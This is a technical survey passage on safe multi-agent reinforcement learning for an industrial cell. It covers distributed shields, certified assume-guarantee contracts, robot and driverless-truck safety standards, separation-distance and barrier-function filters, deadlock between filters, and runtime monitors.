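The first test is a line of cars in which each controlled car must stay between 0 and 200 m behind the car in front. No local shield can guarantee this for a car in the middle, because the car behind might hit it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control the gap ahead. The problem is solved if each car's shield also guarantees that the car never hits the one in front. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee this unconditionally. The next car's shield can then assume that its car won't be hit from behind,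 and so on up the line.

The team tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the computation done. When they cut the maximum distance from 200 to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the distributed one took 3 seconds. At the full 200 m, one local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the team reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

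The shields reduce performance somewhat. The best shielded policy for the ten cars scored 26,435, where lower means that the cars follow more closely. The best policy from MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent learning algorithm, scored 16,854 without a shield. The team inspected this unshielded policy and found that its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash.

### The chemical plant

The second test by Brorholt and colleagues is closer to manufacturing. Ten production units, each with a storage tank and its own agent, pass material to one another and finally to two consumers whose demand varies. Every half second, an agent opens or closes each of its three inflows. It cannot stop material from flowing out, and it observes only its own tank level and a shared timer. The price of material from outside suppliers changes over time, while material from other units is free.

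No tank may reach its limit of 50 units of volume, and tanks 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, may never run empty. Unit 9 cannot keep its tank from running empty on its own, because its one outside supplier delivers at most 3.15 litres per second, which is too little when the consumer draws on both of its connections. It also needs a continued supply from the units upstream.

The team therefore had every agent guarantee that its own tank stays above 0 and below 50. This is stricter than the original requirement, which allows tanks 1 to 8 to run empty. The guarantees for units 1 to 3 need no assumptions, those for units 4 and 5 assume that units 1 to 3 do not run out, and the chain continues down to units 9 and 10. Because the units differ only in whether they have one or two outflows, the software had to compute only two kinds of shield, which took less than one second. The team considered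 a central shield infeasible.

The promises also helped with training. Once no tank can run empty, the supply to units 9 and 10 no longer depends on how the upstream agents behave, so the team could train those two first and then work backwards through the plant. The best policies from each method had these costs:

| Training method | Shield | Best cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after another | Yes | 172 |
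| One central policy for all agents | Yes | 292 |
| MAPPO | No | 291 |

The cost was 41% lower than the central policy's. This is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence about how distributed and central shields compare, because nobody computed a central shield for the plant. The difference between the first two rows comes from the training method. The central policy had to choose among about 3.5 billion joint actions and may have failed to learn. The comparison with MAPPO changes both the shield and the training method, so it cannot isolate the effect of either.

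In both tests, Brorholt and colleagues supplied the promises by hand. They call finding promises an art and leave automating it to future work. Both systems were simulated, with discretised states. The results are strong evidence that shields take little computation when the promises are good, but they provide no evidence about leaking valves or drifting tank sensors.

### Why circular promises need a joint proof

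The guarantees in the plant follow the order in which material flows. The aisle has no such order because V1 and V2 depend on each other.

Circular assumptions are usually unsound. Suppose one proof shows that V1 never enters the aisle if V2 never enters, and another shows that V2 never enters if V1 never enters. If both enter at the same moment, each vehicle's assumption is false, so neither has violated the statement proved about it. The vehicles collide even though both proofs are correct. An ordered chain avoids this because the first agent's guarantee must hold unconditionally.

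Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises but certify all of them together. They call the set of promises, one for each agent, a contract. The software checks it as follows:

1. Confirm that the promises together imply the safety requirement.
2. Build a joint model whose states record the equipment and whether each promise is still intact.
3. Delete every state in which an agent has broken its promise.
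4. Delete every state in which no rectangle of actions is safe. A rectangle is safe if all its combinations, with all their possible outcomes, lead to states that are still in the model.
5. Repeat step 4 until nothing changes. If the initial state is still in the model, the contract is certified, and each agent's side of the rectangle becomes its action mask.

The proof is by induction over time steps. All promises hold at the start. If they hold now and every agent chooses from its mask, they also hold at the next step, because the software has checked every combination. Each agent therefore relies on another's future good behavior only where something enforces it. For instance, if the two agents each promised never to enter the aisle, step 5 would remove "enter" from both masks, so they could not enter simultaneously.

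Certification requires a joint model containing the complete state of all the agents, so it loses the main advantage of the ordered method, which never builds such a model. Each agent must also be able to work out its current mask from the contract and its own observations.

### Choosing a contract by its reward

Several contracts may be safe, but some lead to higher team reward than others. Adalat and colleagues' software generates many candidate contracts from short logical formulas and keeps those that pass certification. During training, it tries the certified contracts in turn and increasingly uses those with the highest recent team reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, when the agents are back in a starting state that the new contract covers.

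If the collection includes a contract that allows the best safe policy, shielding does not lower the best achievable reward. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that policy or that the formulas can express such a contract.

The team tested the method in six small simulated environments:

| Environment | Requirement | Candidate contracts | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car platoon | Every follower keeps a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |
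| Connector, routing on a grid | No agent blocks another's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland, trains on a single track | No train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-based foraging | No agent tries to lift a load without the help it needs from a partner | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | An agent that has passed a door can get back until the goal is reached | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE, warehouse robots | No empty robot blocks one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |

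In Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, no ordinary local shield could enforce the requirement. In Pressure Plate, a very cautious substitute kept the agent away from the doors altogether. Where ordinary local shields could be used, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and their results approached those of a shielded central learner.

These results support the main idea, but the tests were small. Five environments had two controlled agents and the sixth had three, and the team ran each setting only three times. Training times were similar to those of other shields, but they exclude the time to build the collection of contracts, which may be longer than the training time in a real plant. Flatland and RWARE are the environments most similar to the example cell. The Flatland test had two trains on a seven-by-three grid, ran for at most 12 steps, and had malfunctions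 switched off.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Communication during operation | Guarantee in the model | Computing cost | Lost performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central shield | All choices, at every step | Permanent | Exponential in the number of agents | Least, since it blocks only unsafe joint actions |
| Factored shields (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | Within each region and at its borders | Permanent | Depends on how many agents may share a region | Small on most maps, large on one |
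| Dynamic shields (Xiao and colleagues) | Between nearby agents | Disputed if the lookahead is limited | Repeated during operation | Intended to be low, since shields merge only when needed |
| Split central shield (Melcer and colleagues) | None, if all agents can work out the same summary | Permanent | That of a central shield, plus a short extra step | About 5% of safe joint actions on an open grid |
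| Ordered promises (Brorholt and colleagues) | None | Permanent | Seconds, once somebody has written the promises | Cars keep larger gaps than the best unshielded policy |
| Certified contracts (Adalat and colleagues) | None, if each agent can work out its mask | Permanent | A joint computation for every candidate | Small in tests with two or three agents |

Ordered promises look like the best choice for a plant with many similar units and a clear direction of flow. The joint model for two vehicles and one aisle is small enough to certify a contract.

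### Agents that observe only part of the cell

V1 may not be able to see V2 at the far end of the aisle. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) computes local shields for agents that see only their surroundings and cannot communicate. Each shield lists every situation consistent with what its agent has observed. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable in every listed situation that the specification has not already marked as failed.

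The user writes the specification as a small program that defines which situations may follow which. With a fixed plan, this works even for agents that see nothing. In one example, two such agents reach their targets by following a sequence of three safe situations.

The team tested two general specifications with agents that chose at random from the permitted actions. On a grid of four by four cells, nine of them blocked, two unshielded agents collided in 72.7% of runs. Neither shield allowed any collisions. The cautious one mostly kept the agents where they were, and both reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. Results for the more permissive shield depended on how far the agents could see:

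| Agents | Visible radius, in cells | All targets reached | No action guaranteed safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 25.6% | 41.4% |

The last column matters most for a factory. In up to 41.4% of runs, the shield at some point could not offer an agent any action certain to be safe. The zero collision rate is correct, but a real vehicle has to do something then, and even standing still may be unsafe if another vehicle is approaching.

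Yang and Yoshida also count a collision only if two agents end a step in the same cell. Two agents facing each other could therefore swap cells without a recorded collision, although such a swap is impossible in a narrow aisle. Melcer and colleagues treated these swaps as collisions.

All these methods need a model of the equipment. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis try to avoid this by training the masks on observed violations. They report that this significantly reduces violations but does not eliminate them. Their method also assumes that every state has a safe joint action, which is false when a vehicle is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time. A learned mask could make simulator training more efficient, but it could not replace the shield in the cell.

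### A contract for the shared aisle

V1 and V2 may never be in the aisle together. As before, a vehicle that can no longer stop outside counts as inside. The cell controller keeps a record of which vehicle has the claim to the aisle, so the contract has three parties. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be true while V1 and V2 hold the claim:

- V1 is inside only while it holds the claim, $\mathbf{G}(in_1 \rightarrow c_1)$.
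- V2 makes the same promise, $\mathbf{G}(in_2 \rightarrow c_2)$.
- The cell controller never gives the claim to both vehicles, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(c_1 \wedge c_2)$, and never takes it back before the holder has released it.

If both vehicles were inside, both would hold the claim, which the controller's promise rules out. The promises therefore imply the requirement.

They are also circular. V1 can keep its promise only if the controller does not withdraw the claim just as V1 drives in, and the controller can safely pass the claim to V2 only if V1 stays out after releasing it. While V1 waits outside with the claim, it can enter or keep waiting, and the controller can withdraw the claim or leave it in place. Only the combination of entering and withdrawing is unsafe, so this case has the same structure as the example with 0 and 1. The contract forbids the controller from withdrawing the claim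 in this situation, which allows V1 to enter.

V1 could still hold the claim while parked outside, and V2 would never get through. The engineer can add a promise that a working vehicle releases the claim if it has not entered within 30 seconds. Because this promise has a deadline, the software can certify it along with the others.

Adalat and colleagues did not test what happens when agents fail, messages are lost or new agents join, but the conditions of their theorem show how each event would affect this contract.

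Suppose V1 breaks down halfway through the aisle. It still holds the claim, so V2 stays out and the requirement is still met, provided the certified model includes vehicles that stop without warning. V2 cannot deliver until a technician has removed V1 and released the claim by hand. A timetable that gave the vehicles alternate minutes would need no messages, but it would fail here because V2 would drive in when V1's minute ended.

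A brake failure outside the aisle is more dangerous than one inside it. If V1 rolls into the aisle without having claimed it, V2 may already be there. V2's mask does not protect V2 in this case, because the theorem covers only runs in which every agent executes an action from its mask. Once V1 has rolled in, the cell depends on the vehicles' own scanners and on a coordinated fallback that stops both vehicles.

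If the controller fails and restarts with an empty record, it may give the aisle to V2 while V1 is still inside. It should keep the record in memory that survives a restart, or treat the aisle as occupied until it has confirmed the positions of both vehicles.

Lost messages mostly cause delays. If the message that grants the claim is lost, V1 waits and the aisle stays empty. If V1's release is lost, V2 waits until V1 resends it. Neither loss can put two vehicles in the aisle, as long as the controller never treats the absence of a message as a release.

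Late and duplicate messages can be more harmful than lost ones. Suppose the controller sends a grant twice because the first confirmation was slow to arrive. V1 receives the first copy, crosses and releases the claim, and the controller gives the aisle to V2. If the second copy then reaches V1, V1 may enter while V2 is inside. To prevent this, the controller can number its grants, and V1 can ignore any grant whose number does not match its latest request. In the theorem's terms, V1 has to know its current mask, and an old grant gives it the wrong one.

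Suppose a rented forklift, V3, starts using the aisle. The contract places no obligations on V3, and the requirement covers only V1 and V2. V3 can therefore meet V1 in the aisle without any breach of the contract. If the scanners work, both vehicles stop in time, but they then face each other in an aisle too narrow for them to pass.

Modelling V3 as an unpredictable part of the environment would not help, because V1 would again have no safe moment to enter. The engineer has to either keep V3 out physically, for instance with a gate that opens only for the holder of the claim, or include it in a new contract. A driver could request the claim by pressing a button that also controls a barrier. The engineer would then certify the contract for three vehicles and switch to it only while all of them are parked outside the aisle and nobody holds the claim.

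## Limiting robot and vehicle motion near people

The aisle contract keeps V1 and V2 apart, but it does not protect a person who walks into the aisle or reaches past the bench. Conventional safety functions protect that person, but a learned motion policy that was fast in simulation brings little benefit if the safety PLC stops the arm every few minutes. Researchers have therefore developed filters that slow or redirect the arm before a safety function triggers.

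### What the robot standard requires

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into cells. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2025 editions of both parts with those of 2011. The new editions describe several safety functions that can bound a learned arm policy:

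- Speed monitoring checks continuously that the robot stays below a set limit.
- Software limits confine the arm to a defined space, and dynamic limits let that space change with the operating conditions.
- Monitored standstill detects movement of an arm that should be still while its drives have power.
- Two further functions limit the time and the distance the arm needs to stop.
- Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) keeps the arm far enough from people that it can stop before contact.
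- Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but keeps it below the level that causes pain or injury.

The 2011 edition required PL d or SIL 2 for the safety functions of all robots. The 2025 edition accepts PL b or SIL 1 for Class I, which covers robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 N and a speed of up to 250 mm/s. All other robots are Class II and still need PL d or SIL 2. An arm that can move at 1.0 m/s is in Class II, so the standard and the earlier risk graph give the same level. A prescribed test determines whether a robot is in Class I, so a policy that has merely learned to move slowly should not change its class.

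Category 3 hardware is no longer mandatory if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the controls maker KEBA. In a Category 3 architecture, a single fault does not disable the safety function.

Part 2 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. It counts the workpieces and task program as part of that application. A retrained arm policy is arguably a new task program, so the integrator should check whether the risk assessment still covers it. Both parts also call for ways to verify safety settings, such as checksums, which engineers can use to confirm that no software, including the policy, has changed a speed limit or a protected zone.

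According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 2 does not cover integrating robots onto mobile platforms. If the plant mounted the arm on V1, the integrator would also need other standards.

### Driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4 covers V1 and V2. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *ISO 3691-4* (EVS, 2023), lists autonomous mobile robots as well as conventional guided vehicles, so a vehicle with a learned route planner is still in scope. In a guide to the previous edition, TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the control system must safely control speed, stability, load and steering, and that some of these functions rely on the brakes and on personnel detection. According to the trade publication ProcessOnline, the standard sets minimum performance levels for the safety functions and also has requirements for the user, because the "system" includes the building where the trucks drive.

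Trucks usually detect people with a laser scanner that monitors a protective field, an area ahead of the vehicle in which any object triggers a stop. The field must be at least as long as the distance the truck travels after detection. V1 needs 0.9 m to brake from 1.2 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, it travels 1.02 m in total, before any allowance for measurement error. At 0.6 m/s, with the same deceleration and reaction time, it travels 0.29 m.

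Designers therefore often let the scanner switch to a shorter field at low speed, so that the truck doesn't stop for every object near its path. The switch must depend on V1's measured speed, because if it depended on the policy's command, the field could shrink to 0.29 m while V1 was still moving at 1.2 m/s.

The software vendor Fabrico gives a speed limit of 0.3 m/s while personnel detection is muted, for instance when a truck docks at a transfer station. Because this is a vendor's summary, an engineer should confirm the figure in the standard itself. EVS's *prEN ISO 3691-4* (2026) lists a draft revision for comment.

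### The protective separation distance

SSM lets the arm keep working while a person is nearby, provided that it can stop before they meet. The formula for the necessary distance used to be in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) breaks it into the following terms:

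$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at $v_h = 1.6$ m/s while the arm moves towards the person at $v_r = 1.0$ m/s. The system takes $T_r = 0.1$ s to react, and the arm then takes $T_s = 0.3$ s to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | How far the person walks before the arm is still | 0.64 m |
| $v_r T_r$ | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
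| $S_s$ | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the arm's position | 0.02 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.21 m |

More than half of the required distance comes from the person's own movement, which no arm policy can control. An extra 0.2 s of reaction time adds $(1.6 + 1.0) \times 0.2 = 0.52$ m, because the person and the arm both keep moving during the delay. The distance becomes 1.73 m, so the 1.5 m zone specified for the example cell is too small. The arm would also take 0.6 s to stop, longer than the 0.5 s its requirement allows. The cell can tolerate only about 0.1 s of extra delay, and a slow camera or a busy network could easily add that much. The type of stop also affects the distance, because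 cutting power at once and braking under control give different values of $T_s$ and $S_s$.

Engineers can also solve the formula for the arm's speed, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). With the values above and constant deceleration, the arm may move towards the person at up to 1.0 m/s when they are 1.21 m apart, about 0.75 m/s at 1.0 m and 0.5 m/s at 0.81 m. It must be still at 0.48 m. An arm that follows these limits can therefore keep working much closer to the person than one that stops at a single fixed distance.

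The result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses 0.8 m/s because of the small workspace. In the example cell, this assumption would shorten the distance from 1.21 m to 0.89 m, which would be too short if somebody walked in at normal speed.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a map of where operators have stood to propose a zone size that balances robot speed against distance. The software gives the proposal to the people who carry out the risk assessment and does not change the robot controller. This is sensible because the map shows only where people stood in the past.

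### Permitting contact at limited force

PFL limits the energy that reaches the body. If a body region behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$ and tolerates a force $F_{max}$, it can absorb $F_{max}^2/2k$. The robot's speed relative to that region must then satisfy

$$v \le \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. With invented values of 200 N, 50,000 N/m, 10 kg and 1 kg, the limit is about 0.94 m/s.

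A hand that cannot move away tolerates much less energy from contact with a robot than a free hand does. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) limited the robot's energy to 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a hand that the gripper could trap. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the robot can move only about a quarter as fast when it could trap a hand.

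ISO 10218-2 lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions and requires integrators to measure contact forces. Hartmann and colleagues note that the integrator has to choose the critical measurement points from experience. Choosing them is harder with a learned policy because retraining may change the arm's path and create a pinch point where nobody measured. Software limits can keep the arm away from fixtures where it could trap a hand. Without such limits, the measurements have to cover every place the policy could move the arm.

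### Control barrier functions

A motion filter adjusts a learned command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ of the system's state that is zero or positive in every safe state. For a system with dynamics $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, the filter enforces

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \gamma h(x) \ge 0$$

The first two terms add up to the rate at which $h$ changes. $L_f h$ is the part that the command cannot influence, and $L_g h\,u$ is the part that it can. The inequality lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large and forces the fall to slow as $h$ approaches zero. If it always holds, a system that starts with $h \ge 0$ keeps $h \ge 0$. At each control step, the filter solves a quadratic program:

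$$\min_u \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality and} \quad u_{min} \le u \le u_{max}$$

Here $u_\pi$ is the policy's command. This is the projection described for the arm's speed, with a limit that the software recalculates at every step.

Suppose V1 must stay at least 0.5 m from a pallet at distance $d$, so $h = d - 0.5$. If the command is V1's speed, the inequality becomes $v \le \gamma(d - 0.5)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, V1 may drive at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1.5 m away. A larger $\gamma$ lets V1 approach faster but requires harder braking, because a vehicle driving at this limit decelerates at $\gamma v$. At 1.2 m/s, $\gamma = 1$ per second would require braking at 1.2 m/s², but V1 can brake at only about 0.8 m/s². V1 could not slow down fast enough to stay within the filter's limit, and the guarantee would fail.

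With $\gamma = 0.5$, the brakes are strong enough, but V1 may drive at 1.2 m/s only when it is at least 2.9 m from the pallet, even though it could stop in time from 1.4 m. Designers usually avoid this unnecessary restriction by including the stopping distance in $h$.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses control barrier functions to enforce speed and separation monitoring (SSM). The barrier function $h$ is the smallest predicted distance between the person and the arm if the arm began a worst-case stop now, minus a fixed allowance. The prediction uses the person's measured acceleration instead of assuming a constant speed. The paper presents two controllers based on $h$. One lets the arm leave its path freely, while the other can slow the arm along the path and lets it deviate only within set bounds.

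On a physical UR10e robot arm, the bounded controller deviated from the path by an average of 0.0113 m, compared with 0.0232 m for the free controller. In a 15,000-second simulation of a pick-and-place task, the bounded controller completed 789 laps and reached 92.9% of its waypoints, while the free controller completed 994 laps but reached 62.9%. A conventional speed and separation monitoring (SSM) module, which slows the arm but keeps it on the path, completed 41 laps.

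The hardware tests do not support the paper's claim that the framework mathematically guarantees safety. When the person moved quickly, $h$ sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards them, because the arm could not reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance. Their solver also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, and the robot then repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles per second, that is about seven repeats an hour.

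### Keeping a stopping plan available

Finding a suitable $h$ can be difficult. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a complete plan that begins as close as possible to the policy's command and ends in a safe state:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_\pi\|^2$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k), \qquad x_k \in X_{safe}, \qquad x_N \in X_{stop}$$

$F$ is the model of the dynamics, and $X_{stop}$ contains states in which the system can remain safely, such as standstill outside the aisle. The robot executes only $u_0$, and the filter then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, the robot follows the rest of the previous one. The robot stays safe as long as a first plan exists and the real motion stays within the model's error bounds. The method is computationally demanding because the filter has to optimise over many future steps in a few milliseconds.

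Reachability-based checks for robot arms can avoid much of this optimisation. Römer and colleagues' filter only decides whether the arm may continue along its intended path or must brake on it:

1. Take the next short piece of the policy's path and append a full stop along the same path.
2. Compute all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, including its tracking error.
3. Compute all the space the person could occupy in the same period, from their measured position, the measurement error, the sensor delay and their maximum speed and acceleration.
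4. Execute the short piece if the two spaces never overlap, or if the arm's energy at every overlap is below the contact limit.
5. Otherwise, carry out the last stop that passed the check.

The team tested the filter on a physical Franka FR3 arm with policies trained on human demonstrations. In one task, the arm sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table. In another, it took blocks from a moving hand, and in the third, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The team ran each of four combinations of task and policy 30 times with the filter and 30 times without it. On average, the policies completed the task in 80% of runs with the filter and 79% without it. Unfiltered policies broke the safety constraint in 56% of time steps, while filtered policies never did.

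A violation means that the arm could have reached the person with too much energy, so the 56% is not the rate at which the arm hit people. The absence of violations in 120 filtered runs is limited statistical evidence, because the usual 95% bound still allows a violation in about one run in 40. The argument behind the five steps is stronger evidence, provided that its bounds on the person and the arm are correct.

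In the sorting task, the team also tried a filter based on a barrier function, which completed 43% of runs, compared with 80% for the path-following filter. The barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions absent from the training demonstrations, and the policy could not recover. Braking on the path avoided this, partly because the policies observed camera images and joint angles but not speed, so slowing the arm did not give them unfamiliar inputs. Parma and colleagues did not have this problem because their arm followed a fixed trajectory. For a learned arm policy, braking on the path seems the better default, but it does not help with a stationary obstacle because the arm stays in front of it.

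The three filters need different information:

| Filter | About the robot or vehicle | About the person or obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion, actuator limits and a suitable $h$ | Position and speed, and also acceleration in Parma and colleagues' version |
| Predictive filter | A model with known error over the whole plan, and a safe final state | Limits on movement during the whole plan |
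| Reachability check | Shape, braking ability and maximum tracking error | Position with known error, sensor delay, maximum speed and acceleration |

### Safety-rated functions and research software

Safety-rated versions of the conventional limits already exist. ISO 10218 specifies performance levels for them, and Hartmann and colleagues expect its new requirements to cause little disruption because leading manufacturers have already built many of them into their products. Driverless trucks also have safety-rated personnel detection and braking. Parma and colleagues report that certified systems for tracking people in real time are starting to reach the market.

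The filters are research software. Parma and colleagues ran theirs in Python on a desktop computer, and neither they nor Römer and colleagues claim a PL or SIL. A safety-rated version would need reliable hardware, reliable person tracking, and evidence that the solver always finishes in time.

Until then, the filter belongs outside the safety function, with conventional SSM behind it. This arrangement removes some of the filter's benefit, because much of the difference between 789 and 41 laps comes from replacing the conventional speed limit with a less cautious prediction. The arm must still obey the conventional limit even where the filter would allow more speed, so the filter can help mainly by steering the arm away early enough to avoid a stop.

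### When filters block one another

A filter can keep robots from colliding but also keep them from reaching their goals. Suppose V1 and V2 meet at the handover point and both policies command "forward". At the minimum distance, each filter corrects its vehicle's command to zero. The situation is the same at the next step, so both filters output zero again. As in a job deadlock, the vehicles remain stopped even though every component works correctly.

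Deadlock is common. In a long experiment with several vehicles, *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) found it with every barrier-function method tested. Its remedy was to detect vehicles that kept similar headings for some time and make them turn away from each other for 100 time steps, with the safety filter still active. *FORMULA* (2026) describes robot teams that stall in narrow passages because their barrier constraints are too restrictive. Its method temporarily shifts the team's target when safety penalties dominate and a robot hardly moves. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) also uses an indicator to decide when to intervene. V1 and V2 do not have the free space in the aisle to turn away from each other.

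Other methods try to prevent the stall. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) makes small changes to the robots' velocities before they block one another, without a central controller. Its proof assumes that no two robots have the same velocity. Two stopped robots violate this assumption, so the method has to act before both have stopped.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a central controller for robots whose paths cross. The controller's quadratic program balances each robot's own command against a table of preferences for which robot should yield. These preferences influence the crossing order but do not fix it. In simulation, the robot with priority failed 10 m before the crossing and braked, and the other robot went first.

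The proof starts with every robot stopped before the crossing. If every robot's own controller commands it to move forward and one robot has priority over all the others, the program must give at least one robot a positive acceleration, so the standstill cannot last. A learned policy may break the first condition, because it can learn to wait. The proof also does not cover breakdowns. If a robot fails inside the crossing, the other one stops at the edge and stays there. The simulations involved only two robots, and the team did not test the method on hardware.

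In the example cell, the claim to the aisle already determines which vehicle goes first. The engineer can give the waiting vehicle a target outside the aisle, so the two filters never receive conflicting commands. At the handover point, however, if the arm's scanner cannot distinguish V1 from a person, the arm stops whenever V1 docks, and V1 never receives its part. The safety PLC could switch to a zone that leaves out V1's outline, but only after a safety-rated sensor has confirmed that V1 is docked and still. As with muting, the PLC could not rely on a message from a learned policy for this confirmation.

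## Monitoring whether the guarantees still hold

Every guarantee described so far depends on conditions that can change during a shift. V1's brakes wear, a scanner window gets dirty, or a breakdown sends the arm along paths it seldom took in training. A runtime monitor checks such conditions while the cell is working and can show when a proof no longer applies.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, lists runtime monitoring among the methods that scale well but give weaker guarantees. A monitor examines only the run in progress, whereas verification before deployment covers every behaviour of a model.

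### Four kinds of monitor

Monitors differ mainly in what they check. The table gives one example of each for the example cell, with invented limits.

| What it checks | Signal | Decision rule | Response | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The requirement itself | V1's position and the record of aisle grants | Alarm if V1 passes its last stopping point without a grant | Stop both vehicles | The alarm comes when V1 has already broken the rule |
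| An assumption behind a shield | V1's deceleration in a daily test stop | Alarm below 0.75 m/s², if the shield assumes at least 0.7 | Lower V1's speed limit | Nobody wrote the assumption down, so it has no monitor |
| Whether the policy's inputs are familiar | Camera images, joint angles, mix of jobs | Alarm if a score exceeds its level in normal runs | Slow the arm or use a fixed dispatching rule | A harmless change raises the score, or a dangerous one does not |
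| Health and timing | Age and sequence number of each message, computing time per cycle | Alarm if V2's last position is more than 0.3 s old | Treat V2's position as unknown | A frozen sensor keeps sending the same value on time |

A monitor that checks the requirement itself rarely gives a false alarm, but it warns later than other monitors. A check for unfamiliar inputs can warn much earlier, though it is wrong much more often.

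### Turning a rule into an automaton

*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) lists three steps for setting up such a check: specify the property, build the monitor, and instrument the system so that the monitor receives the right observations.

Take the rule that V1 must not enter the aisle until the cell controller has released the aisle to it by granting the claim. Let $g_1$ be true at the step when the grant arrives. For a single trip, the rule is

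$$\neg in_1 \;\mathbf{W}\; g_1$$

The operator $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", requires the left side to hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone) gives the usual definition of a monitor for such formulas. Its verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. The verdict is unknown while V1 waits outside, becomes true if V1 receives a grant, and becomes false if V1 enters without one.

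V1 makes many trips, so a practical monitor has to start again after each one. It also needs a memory, because a grant is a message that arrives at one instant. A small automaton provides this memory:

| Present state | Grant arrives | V1 enters | V1 leaves | V1 gives back the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | Cleared | **Violated** | – | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Inside | – | Waiting |
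| Inside | Inside | – | Cleared | **Violated** |

The monitor stays in the violated state until somebody resets it. The dashes mark events that should be impossible, so the monitor should report a sensor fault if one occurs. The verdict is never "true" over repeated trips, because the next trip might still break the rule. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield may need the same kind of memory to determine which actions it can still allow.

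The third step, instrumentation, needs the most care. Suppose a late copy of an old grant reaches V1, and the monitor receives grants only through V1's software. The automaton moves from "waiting" to "cleared", V1 drives in, and the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor should therefore read the numbered grants from the controller's own record and detect entry with a sensor at the aisle entrance. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) attaches one monitor to each component's contract in systems built on ROS, a widely used robot software framework. These monitors observe only the messages that components publish, so they would not detect a vehicle that enters the aisle without reporting its position.

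### Measuring the distance to a violation

The automaton gives no warning as V1 approaches the limit. Signal temporal logic can supply one, because each formula has a robustness value $\rho$ that is positive when the run satisfies it and negative when the run violates it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a software library for such monitors, define it step by step from the formula:

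$$\rho(y > c) = y - c, \qquad \rho(\varphi \vee \psi) = \max(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi))$$

For an "always" requirement, the robustness $\rho$ is the smallest margin over the period. In one example, a signal must stay at or below 1.1. One run satisfies this with a robustness of +0.048, and another violates it with −0.198.

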